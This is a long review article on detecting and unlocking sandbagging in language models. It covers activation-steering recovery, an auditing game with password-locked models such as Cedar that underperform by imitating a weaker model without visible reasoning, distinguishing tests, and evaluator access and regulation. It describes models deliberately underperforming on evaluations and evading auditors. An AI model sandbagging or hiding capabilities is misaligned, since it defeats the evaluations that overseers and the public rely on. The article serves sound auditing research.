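An auditor who can change a model's activations can try to stop it from holding back as it answers a question. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, propose an account of when this should work. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared running list of activations called the residual stream. In their causal model, early layers write a signal to hold back along one direction in this stream, and a later layer reads that signal and determines the answer.

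To find the direction at a given layer, they ran each model on 40 questions in an honest condition and a locked one. Let $\bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{locked}}$ be the average activations in the two conditions. The direction $v$ and the edit are

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{honest}}-\bar{h}_{\text{locked}}}{\|\bar{h}_{\text{honest}}-\bar{h}_{\text{locked}}\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h + (\bar{h}_{\text{honest}}\cdot v - h\cdot v)\,v$$

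The edit sets the part of the activations that lies along $v$ to its honest average and leaves everything else unchanged. The recovery measure is the share of the gap between locked and honest accuracy that the edit closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with the edit}-\text{locked accuracy}}{\text{honest accuracy}-\text{locked accuracy}}$$

In one run, Llama-3-8B had learned through reinforcement learning to fail whenever the prompt announced an evaluation. It answered 91% of science questions correctly in the honest condition and 26% in the locked one. The edit raised its locked accuracy to about 88%, so

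$$R = \frac{0.88-0.26}{0.91-0.26} = \frac{0.62}{0.65} \approx 0.95$$

Tan and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that held back because of instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Editing a single layer closed at least 70% of the performance gap in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. When they applied the same edits to a second set of science questions, 25 runs met that threshold and the median recovery was 82%.

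The timing of the edit explains much of the variation. If the edit comes too early, later layers can re-record the decision to hold back, and if it comes too late, the model has already settled on an answer. In one failed run, the model was still recording the decision at layer 26 but had begun to settle on an answer around layer 24. Editing one layer closed 44% of the gap, and editing every layer in the upper two thirds closed 95%.

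Single-layer edits failed in all 15 runs on circuit-broken models, and the median recovery was 2%. Circuit breaking makes each middle layer rewrite all the activations, so there is no point at which the decision is already encoded but the answer has not begun to form.

Tan and colleagues tried another edit on models with a password. They stored what the attention heads compute from the password, then inserted it at every layer while the model answered a question without the password. This restored full performance, even in the circuit-broken models. But they proved that the edit is mathematically equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so an auditor who knows the password gains nothing from it.

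A wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one. The models had learned to respond to a type of string, so an auditor might unlock some models without finding the exact password.

Sanctioned suppression built into the weights usually has no switch, so there is no honest condition for calculating $v$. An auditor might be able to take the honest activations from a reference checkpoint, but the two models may represent the same text differently, and Tan and colleagues did not try this. The method is much better suited to suppression applied while the model runs. If a developer weakens answers with a steering vector, the auditor can compare activations with the vector on and off, and editing along the direction of the difference should undo most of the effect.

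### From model organisms to real audits

Most of these experiments rely on a known switch, usually a password or an instruction to fail. Researchers can use the switch to measure the honest score, which serves as the target for elicitation and is needed to calculate recovery. In a real audit, nobody knows the honest score, so if a method raises a model from 30% to 45%, the auditor can't tell whether it has closed the whole gap or a quarter of it. A reference checkpoint can supply a target for a sanctioned suppression, but only if the checkpoint isn't holding back performance too.

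Hidden skills may also be easier to find in these organisms than in other models because of how the organisms were trained. For most tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same base model to do the task well, then taught the locked model to imitate that copy when it saw the password. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which reasons about when to hold back might adapt to an auditor's attempts to draw out its skills, unlike one that has learned a fixed habit. Such a model might also be easier to catch if it has to write down its reasoning.

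Most tasks in these studies have checkable answers. For open-ended research, auditors may be unable to write a reference answer or agree on a reward. Even where good demonstrations exist, fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's answers may disrupt the way it works and lower its score.

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it, so an auditor can apply the same training to a model that isn't holding back and compare the gains. In the auditing game, a single programming demonstration raised the harmless reference model's score on some unrelated reasoning tasks by 10 points. A gain of that size in a suspect model would be weak evidence that it had been holding back.

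Researchers could directly test whether these methods can identify sanctioned suppression by starting with two copies of one model. They would unlearn a domain in the first, train the second to hold back until both scored the same, and then apply every method to both. Łucki and colleagues came close to this test for fine-tuning when they compared NPO with refusal training, and the two models recovered by similar amounts. None of the studies of prompting, noise or activation edits described above made such a comparison.

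## Working out which kind of underperformance it is

Elicitation can raise a model's score without explaining why it was low. The strongest evidence on how hard the cause is to find comes from an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation, published in December 2025. The blue team correctly classified only one of the five models before it was allowed to train them, and two afterwards.

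### The auditing game

The two password-locked sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, underperformed by imitating a weaker model. The blue team had 160 person-hours without training access and then 80 with it. A classification counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or gave a harmless model at most 50%.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
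|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Before the team could train the models, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated some of its estimates because the rules rewarded confidence, so the estimates are a poor guide to what the team believed.

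Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. An auditor who expects 70% from a model that scores 30% could easily do the same.

Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also raised Baobab's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 points, and the team continued to suspect Baobab. UK AISI's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, concludes that such training removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. The time limit partly explains the final result. The team never trained Yew, and it never trained any model on the hacking puzzles. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak.

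The game did not include a sanctioned suppression, though real auditors have to deal with models that have one. The rules did not allow a harmless model to score more than five points below its original version, because the organisers knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost a capability. They even left out the hacking puzzles for Baobab and Maple, whose scores had fallen by about ten points as a side effect of fine-tuning.

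### How often a flag is right

False alarms matter so much because most models are probably not holding back. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the models an auditor tests are holding back, and that a test detects 90% of those. If $b$ is the share holding back, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model really is holding back is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

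Out of 1,000 models, 50 are holding back, and the test catches 45 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, it also flags 380 of the other 950, so only about 11% of the flagged models are holding back. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 47 or 48 of the other 950, and the share rises to about 49%.

Real tests are somewhat less accurate than the better of these. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports a method that detects 67% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 5% of models are holding back, a flag from this method would be right about 41% of the time. The share may also be lower than that. UK AISI found no overt signs of sandbagging in one set of its testing runs. If the share is 1%, a flag from a test with 90% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate is right about 15% of the time.

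Using a second test as good as the first would raise the figure from 49% to about 94%, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. In the auditing game they didn't. Baobab's double negatives looked strange to people reading its transcripts and also set off the probes. An auditor should therefore combine tests that depend on different things, and know what each explanation predicts before running them:

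| Test | Declared suppression in the weights | Holding back when tested | Side effect of other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the declared boundary | Largest deficit on the target, smaller on its neighbours | Any pattern, including one that matches the boundary | Usually unrelated to the boundary |
| Ask in exam style and casually | Little difference | Better when asked casually | Little difference, unless the wording is the trigger |
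| Reorder or paraphrase the questions | Depends on the method | Sometimes fixed positions or shifting answers | Varies |
| Read the reasoning | Confusion or honest mistakes | Sometimes a plan to do badly | Sometimes low effort |
| Look for marks of unlearning | Present after unlearning, absent after filtering | Absent, unless unlearning caused it | Absent |

### Whether the deficit follows the declared boundary

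Suppressing a model's hacking skills should not make it worse at history. If the deficit extends far beyond the declared scope and closely related skills, either the suppression caused collateral damage or something else is wrong. Cedar would have looked suspicious if its developer had declared a hacking suppression, because it also held back on science questions and at noughts and crosses.

Oak would have passed, since its deficit was limited to hacking puzzles. But it underperformed only when the prompt listed the available tools with the usual four-space indentation, and did better with two spaces. Removing knowledge of hacking would not make the skill depend on indentation. An auditor should therefore vary irrelevant details inside the declared domain and also test the tasks around it.

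A deficit that matches the boundary is weak evidence of sanctioned suppression. Safety training teaches models which subjects are dangerous, and developers mostly suppress domains because they are dangerous. A model that is reluctant to help design a virus will do badly on the same questions as one whose developer removed its virology knowledge.

### Changing the signs of a test

To find out whether a deficit depends on being tested, an auditor can write each question twice, once as an exam item and once as a casual message with loose spelling and punctuation. Both versions should be open-ended, since a list of four options makes almost any question look like a test. The auditor also needs to know how much the change of style matters to a model that isn't holding back:

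$$C = (\text{casual}_{\text{suspect}} - \text{exam}_{\text{suspect}}) - (\text{casual}_{\text{reference}} - \text{exam}_{\text{reference}})$$

Suppose the suspect model scores 30% on the exam versions and 61% on the casual ones, while the reference checkpoint scores 70% and 68%. Then $C$ is $31 - (-2) = 33$ points. A suppression in the weights should give a $C$ near zero, because the model lacks the knowledge however the question is worded.

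Suppression applied while the model runs can produce the same gap. A classifier trained on formal descriptions of laboratory work may not recognise a chatty question about it, so the auditor should turn the classifiers off first. The auditor should also count refusals separately, because a model may refuse one version more often than the other. A gap near zero doesn't rule out underperformance, since the model may recognise both versions as tests or hold back on the subject in every context.

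Context can also change a model's answers when the model has no strategy about tests. *model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* describes an experiment on 494 requests for medical advice, each rewritten in two ways. In one version of a request, the user describes a husband's slurred speech, which they noticed while sorting receipts for a charity drive. In the other, the receipts are fake and the user has been pocketing the donations. Models gave the dishonest user shorter answers with fewer points, even after the researchers excluded refusals, but the answers were no less accurate. The effect was small and not always consistent. It also appeared in models altered not to refuse, so leftover refusal training may not fully explain it. An auditor who changes the style of a question should keep the user's apparent character the same.

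The same researchers and another group separately failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for customers who are politically sensitive in China. This considerably weakens what had been the most specific public example of a side effect in a released model.

### Reordering and paraphrasing questions

A model that wants to fail a multiple-choice test may take a shortcut and favour certain positions. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this with 2,000 ten-option questions. The measure was how evenly a model spread its answers over the $k$ positions:

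$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers at position $i$. $H$ is 1 if the model uses all positions equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. When Llama-3-8B was answering normally, $H$ was 0.972. When it was prompted to do badly, $H$ fell to 0.681 and the model chose E for 51.2% of questions.

Cacioli then rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new letter. The model still chose E 49.9% of the time. It scored 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, while its average when answering honestly was 38.0%. The result was less clear for individual questions, because the model kept the same letter only 37.3% of the time. The other two models in the study largely ignored the instruction to do badly. Cacioli did not measure how often the test would flag a model that isn't holding back.

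Deliberate suppression can leave the same pattern. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a smaller one, using an adapter with adjustable strength. They could lower its score on multiple-choice questions to within 1.9 points of a chosen target. At the strongest setting, 97% of the new mistakes were answers of D. The same method made two Llama models favour A. The smaller Qwen model spread its mistakes almost evenly, with at most 27% on any letter, so the preference didn't come from the model being imitated. An odd preference for one letter suggests that a model isn't simply weak, but it doesn't show whether the developer or the model caused the deficit.

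The suppressed model also got an unusual mix of easy and hard questions right. At the same overall accuracy, it solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, while the smaller model solved 15%. But on tasks that required calling a software tool, the suppressed Qwen model's mistakes looked much like the weaker model's, so a natural-looking pattern of mistakes doesn't rule out deliberate suppression.

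A very low score is more informative. If a model's choice of letter has nothing to do with the right answer, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{c} p_c\,q_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of questions whose right answer is the letter $c$, and $q_c$ is the share for which the model chooses $c$. This cannot be lower than the smallest $p_c$, or roughly a quarter on a balanced four-option test. When Gan and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30%, both scored 1.2%. The models must have recognised most of the right answers in order to avoid them.

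The calculation assumes that every answer is a valid letter, so the auditor has to exclude refusals and gibberish, which would lower the score for other reasons. The result also doesn't show who wanted the model to fail. Some unlearning methods train a model on wrong answers, which could teach it to avoid the right ones.

Paraphrasing works for open-ended questions too. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes cross-context consistency, or C³, which involves asking a question in several ways and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. The idea is that a model that doesn't know the answer tends to be confused in the same way each time, while one that is pretending has to choose how to look weak each time, and its choices are inconsistent. C³ needs only text access and no examples of sandbagging. The 67% detection rate that Lin and colleagues report comes from this method.

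But a model can also give inconsistent answers because its knowledge is partial. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats consistency across contexts as a measure of an answer's credibility, which implies that poorly supported answers are less stable. Unlearning may leave a model with this kind of partial knowledge. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, cite earlier evidence that unlearned models behave inconsistently across settings. Before relying on C³, an auditor should measure how consistent a model is after the same suppression.

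### Reading the reasoning and asking the model

A written plan to fail is the most direct evidence of holding back. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the reasoning behind the deliberately wrong answers from Chaudhary's experiment. The researchers searched it with a list of 22 terms and with another AI model that could recognise indirect phrasing. They found no case in which the failure seemed to arise entirely outside the written reasoning. Those models had to work out from the prompt that they should fail, so unsurprisingly they wrote it down.

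Training can build in the habit without any such reasoning. In one question, Cedar had to count someone's musical instruments from a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With the password, it counted 11. Without the password, it went through the list in the same careful style, but counted the trombones as one item and got 8. The weaker model it imitated made a similar mistake and got 6. The blue team found nothing suspicious in any of Cedar's transcripts.

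Reading transcripts also produced false accusations. An AI agent that the blue team used to look for suspicious patterns took Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as a possible sign that the model was controlling its score, because it was so close to 50%. A plan to fail is strong evidence when an auditor finds one, but its absence shows little about a model that may have learned to fail by imitation.

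Asking a model whether it is sandbagging doesn't help much. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, falsely admitted to sandbagging on three questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on six. Three other ordinary models made no false admissions. In the auditing game, the sandbaggers gave incriminating answers no more often than the harmless models did.

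Detectors trained to recognise lies do well mainly on the kinds they were trained on. Anthropic fine-tuned open models to say whether they had lied. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

### Marks left by unlearning

Unlearning can change a model's behaviour even on subjects the developer did not target. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell original models from ones unlearned with methods including RMU and NPO. It detected unlearning with over 90% accuracy even from responses to prompts unrelated to the forget set. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models, and easier to detect from a model's activations just before the output than from its text. Using activations, the classifier also detected RMU in models it had not seen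 in training.

An auditor could use such marks to check a developer's claim that unlearning caused a deficit. If a detector that reliably recognises the declared method finds nothing, the claim becomes doubtful. A negative result would not be surprising if the developer had filtered the training data instead.

The auditor might also be able to tell from the marks what the developer removed. Chen and colleagues could tell from a model's outputs whether a question belonged to the forget set. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an outsider may be able to infer what was unlearned even when the model no longer reveals the knowledge. If the inferred targets include chemistry and the declared scope covers only virology, the auditor can ask the developer about the chemistry.

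Evidence of unlearning doesn't show that anyone authorised it or that it explains the whole deficit. A model can show signs of sanctioned suppression and also have learned to underperform. A classifier trained only on original and unlearned models may also mistake ordinary fine-tuning for unlearning, and probes have the same problem.

### Why probes need matched controls

A probe learns whatever best separates the examples it trains on. If all the examples of sandbagging come from a fine-tuned model and all the honest ones from its base model, the probe can succeed by detecting the fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained this way flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of the examples from two harmlessly fine-tuned models as sandbagging.

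Detectors that read text have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues tested one that had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. Lin and colleagues also tested a method that uses a trusted AI model to rate how suspicious an answer is, and found that it tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious. Any model with a suppressed skill gives many wrong answers, so the two groups of examples also need to be similar in accuracy.

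A matched control is a second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the same prompts with the same settings and number of steps, but without the behaviour in question. To distinguish sanctioned suppression from holding back, the auditor needs one copy trained to do each, and the two should score about the same. A probe that tells them apart is at least not relying on the presence of fine-tuning or on low accuracy, since both copies share these.

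The auditor should train several matched pairs and test the probe on pairs it has not seen, because one pair isn't enough. In experiments by Soopal and colleagues, a probe with a matched control worked almost perfectly within one training run. But when they trained on four runs and tested on a fifth, only one of the five held-out runs met their standard.

Probes also need a suitable baseline from ordinary use. In the auditing game, Maple looked deceptive compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not compared with a larger, more varied set. Even so, probes trained on honest and dishonest statements gave consistently high scores to Cedar, which had fooled every reader of its transcripts, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result.

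### Replaying the suppression

A more direct approach is to repeat the suppression and see how much of the deficit it produces. No published audit seems to have done this, so the name "replay test" and the numbers that follow are inventions for illustration. The auditor takes the reference checkpoint, applies the declared suppression to it with the developer's own data and settings, and gives the result the same test as the shipped model. If the reference checkpoint scores $R$, the replay $P$ and the shipped model $S$, the deficit has two parts:

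$$R - S = (R-P) + (P-S)$$

If the reference scores 70%, the replay 40% and the shipped model 28%, the declared suppression accounts for 30 of the 42 missing points, and the other 12 are unexplained. If the replay had scored 20% instead, the shipped model's score would be higher than expected from the declared suppression, perhaps because later training had partly undone it.

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the closest published method. It estimates how a model's behaviour would have changed without one stage of its training, using the course of the training instead of training the model again. This would take much less compute than a replay, but the result is approximate, and they tested the method on image classification and toxic text detection, not on suppression.

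The 12 points could be an accident of training. Two runs of the same procedure differ if they start from different random seeds, so the auditor has to repeat the replay. For $n$ replays with average $\bar{P}$ and standard deviation $s$, a further run of the same procedure should fall in this range 95% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve:

$$\bar{P} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 for five replays and 4.30 for three. Suppose five replays score 36%, 38%, 40%, 41% and 45%. Their average is 40% and their standard deviation is 3.4 points, so the range runs from about 30% to 50%, and the shipped model's 28% is just outside it. Three replays at 36%, 40% and 44% would give a range from 20% to 60%, and the auditor could conclude nothing from the shipped model's 12-point shortfall.

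Real variation between training runs may not follow a bell curve. In eight runs, Soopal and colleagues used the same procedure to teach a model to fail mathematics problems. Seven runs lowered accuracy by 44 to 49 points, but the eighth lowered it by only 4, although nothing looked wrong during training. The final weights also differed between machines, even with the same seed, so a replay can't be expected to match the shipped model exactly.

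The order of training also matters. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then made each model unlearn the same dataset. The effect on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20% between orders. Models generally unlearned a dataset most slowly when they had been trained on it last. If a developer suppressed hacking skills first and then trained the model to be an assistant, the auditor should repeat both stages in that order. A replay without the assistant training could leave a gap caused by the combination of the two stages.

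The auditor can measure that combination with two more models:

| Model | Score | Loss from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | 70% | 0 |
| Suppression only | 40% | 30 points |
| Later training only | 68% | 2 points |
| Suppression, then later training | 30% | 40 points |
| Shipped model | 28% | 42 points |

The two stages lower the score by 30 and 2 points separately but by 40 together, so their interaction accounts for 8. Only 2 of the 12 points that the simple replay left unexplained remain, and those could easily be chance. An auditor who had stopped after the first replay might have concluded that the model was holding back.

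A replay is practical for unlearning and other changes to a finished model, and easy for a classifier or a module that the developer can switch on and off. Replaying data filtering means repeating pretraining, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

### Holding back inside the declared domain

The hardest case to notice is a model that holds back on exactly the tasks its developer meant to suppress. Suppose the developer states in the declared scope that a score will fall from 70% to 10%. The unlearning lowers the model's ability only to 40%, but the model has also learned to do badly on tests of this kind, so it scores 10%. The suppression appears to have worked, so nobody has a reason to investigate. This could happen if a developer keeps training until the test score reaches the target, because that rewards anything that lowers the score. Replaying only the unlearning would expose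 the problem, because the resulting model would score 40%, but replaying the entire procedure might teach the second model to hold back as well.

If the shipped model and the replay score differently, the auditor can train both on the same demonstration and compare them again. Suppose the shipped model rises from 28% to 41% and the replay from 40% to 43%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 2, which suggests that the shipped model could already do most of what it seemed unable to do. If both models instead rise by 3 points, the gap remains, and the shipped model may have lost more of the skill. The replay is a better comparison than an ordinary harmless model because it has had the same suppression.

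This comparison fails if the suppression itself trains a model to hold back, as Taylor and colleagues suspect shallow unlearning can. The replay would then hold back too, and there would be no gap between the two models. Recovery tests could still show that both retain the skill. If the reference checkpoint was already holding back on dangerous subjects, its 70% would understate what the model could do before the suppression. The auditor should therefore run the exam and casual versions of the questions on all three models.

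Very strong suppression hides almost any other underperformance. If suppression lowers a multiple-choice score to the 25% expected from guessing, a model that also holds back can stay at 25%, and the replay will match its score exactly.

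## Records and access an auditor needs

Most tests that can separate a sanctioned suppression from learned underperformance depend on something only the developer has. Each missing item leaves a particular question open:

| Record or permission | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Declaration of scope, written before the audit | Did the suppression go further than the developer intended? |
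| Reference checkpoint | How much did performance fall, and on which tasks? |
| The suppression's data and settings | How much of the fall did the suppression cause? |
| Checkpoints from before and after the suppression | At which stage of training did the score fall? |
| Permission to fine-tune | Is the capability still in the weights? |
| Proof that the model tested is the model served | Do the results apply to the model people use? |

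The developer has to write the declaration before the audit, because a developer who writes it afterward can define the suppression to include whatever damage the auditor found. The declaration should also name the people who approved the suppression, since no test can show that anyone did. To prove that the declaration existed before the audit without revealing its contents, the developer can publish its hash beforehand. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor later receives the declaration and checks that it produces the same hash. A dishonest developer could write several declarations, publish a hash for each and reveal the most convenient one, so each suppression should have exactly one declaration.

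A checkpoint saved just before the suppression isn't always a good reference, because it also lacks any training that came afterwards. A second copy that had the later training without the suppression is better, but developers have little reason to make one unless somebody asks in advance.

Auditors can use a series of checkpoints to find when the deficit appeared. If a model scores 70% before unlearning, 40% just after it and 28% at release, it lost the last 12 points in later training. Running the same test on three checkpoints takes much less compute than replaying the suppression, but it can't show whether the later training would have lowered the score by 12 points without the unlearning.

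Outside testers have seldom had a series of checkpoints to compare. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that until recently outside testers often tested only the final version, shortly before release. It argues that this misses problems arising earlier in development. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but an auditor can't use one early checkpoint to tell when a deficit appeared without others to compare it with.

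Auditors also often lack permission to fine-tune the model. UK AISI notes that outside testers don't always have access to training, even though fine-tuning was the most reliable way to restore hidden performance in its auditing game. A developer that doesn't want to hand over its weights could run the training on the auditor's examples and return the model's answers. In that case, the auditor should choose the training settings, because a failure to restore performance may only mean that the developer trained the model badly.

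### What each level of access can establish

With API access, an auditor can measure what users get. For Claude Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, that is the score with the filters on, not the score the weights can reach. The auditor can still compare exam-style questions with casual ones, or notice a score far below chance. But they can't switch off the classifiers, so a gap between scores on two topics could come from the weights or from the software around them.

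Testing a version with the safeguards removed answers that question, because if the score jumps, the classifiers were responsible. If that version also lacks refusal training and the auditor can read its raw reasoning, the auditor can more easily rule out refusals and written plans to fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had part of this access when it prepared its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see private information about how they used and monitored AI. An auditor with this level of access who still measures 30% can't tell whether the developer filtered the data, made the model unlearn the skill or accidentally taught it to hold back.

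To tell sanctioned suppression from learned underperformance, an auditor needs full internal access to the model, including its weights, its training records and permission to train it. Even then, the auditor sees only the records that the developer kept and chose to show. A company that wanted to hide suppression could leave out one file, and an auditor without a complete list of training runs might never notice that it was missing.

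Talking to staff makes such an omission harder. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It also had Anthropic confirm its main assumptions in writing at the start. To check for suppression, an auditor could have the company state in writing whether anyone had reduced a capability on purpose, and in which training runs. It would be easier to hold the company accountable for a false answer than for a vague sentence in a system card.

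### The access that assessors have been given

Anthropic has the most open arrangement so far. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work on company equipment in the company's offices, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they can use Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

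METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing but can't check the reasoning. An audit of a suppression could easily end the same way, since training data and settings are among the information companies guard most closely.

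OpenAI announced a pilot with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests.
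- Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

None of them is there to audit a suppression, but some of the access would be useful for that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of what Apollo Research will receive in its first stage: selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, "training intervention records" and computing power for independent tests. If the right material is selected, this would cover much of the table above.

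The publication terms fit a suppression audit less well. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. An auditor might learn only in conversation whether a manager approved a suppression. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of the work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

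Transluce discloses in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is not allowed to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Reference checkpoints are nearly always internal models, so an auditor under the same term could measure the collateral damage of a suppression but be unable to publish the comparison. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce can also publish which access requests OpenAI refused, so an auditor with the same right could report that a developer refused to provide a reference checkpoint.

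OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Auditors also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, stressed the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported. A second auditor can repeat a suppression audit only if the developer keeps the old checkpoints and data.

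### What the law asks for

The most detailed official guidance on elicitation is the safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, which should minimise the risk that evaluators underestimate a model or that the model deceives them. The Code cites sandbagging as an example of such deception and fine-tuning as one elicitation method. Signatories' elicitation effort must at least match what likely misusers of the model could manage. Outside evaluators should also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards.

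These commitments help an auditor find a hidden capability, but they are much less useful for explaining why a capability is missing. Signatories describe their safety measures to the EU's regulator, the AI Office. That description should include any suppression intended as a safeguard, but the Code doesn't require a list of target tasks, the expected drop in performance or the acceptable loss on other tasks.

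The AI Act requires developers to document their training methods and how they filtered their data, and to give these records to the AI Office on request. They must also tell companies that build products on a model about its capabilities and limitations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish any general restrictions on how people may use them, which are different from limits on what the models can do. Neither law expressly requires a developer to tell the public that it weakened a model on purpose. A regulator could probably discover a data filter from the documentation, but an ordinary customer would have to rely on what the developer chose to publish.

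### Guarantees about the model that users get

Users can learn little about the answers they receive from an audit of the weights, even if the audit is correct. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* makes this argument about the published documents in which companies describe how they train their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that the model should help as well as it can or be open about where it is falling short. The company could train Claude to that standard and then, without changing the standard, weaken its answers from outside the model, as it did with Fable 5's hidden limit.

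Forethought, a research organisation, is more concerned about the other uses this makes possible. A classifier could make an honest model less honest on one sensitive question, or make an impartial one favour a company. The operator could target a single group or person, and withdraw the change before anyone had enough evidence to notice it. Once a company has the tools, a government could press it to use them.

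Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered one would then have a clear reason to report it. The pledge should also require prominent disclosure. Otherwise it would have done little in the Fable 5 case, because Anthropic had disclosed the limit in its system card. Forethought also proposes a "system spec", a standard of behaviour for the whole product, including the classifiers and hidden instructions around the model. An auditor could test a served model against it. But the spec would still be a promise, and Forethought concedes that the protection is rather weak until third parties can verify it.

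Cryptography could eventually provide some of that verification. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic and its collaborators describe a system in which a provider commits to one model and then proves that each answer came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the system addresses a problem for both evaluators and customers, who cannot otherwise confirm which model is being served. The provider first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

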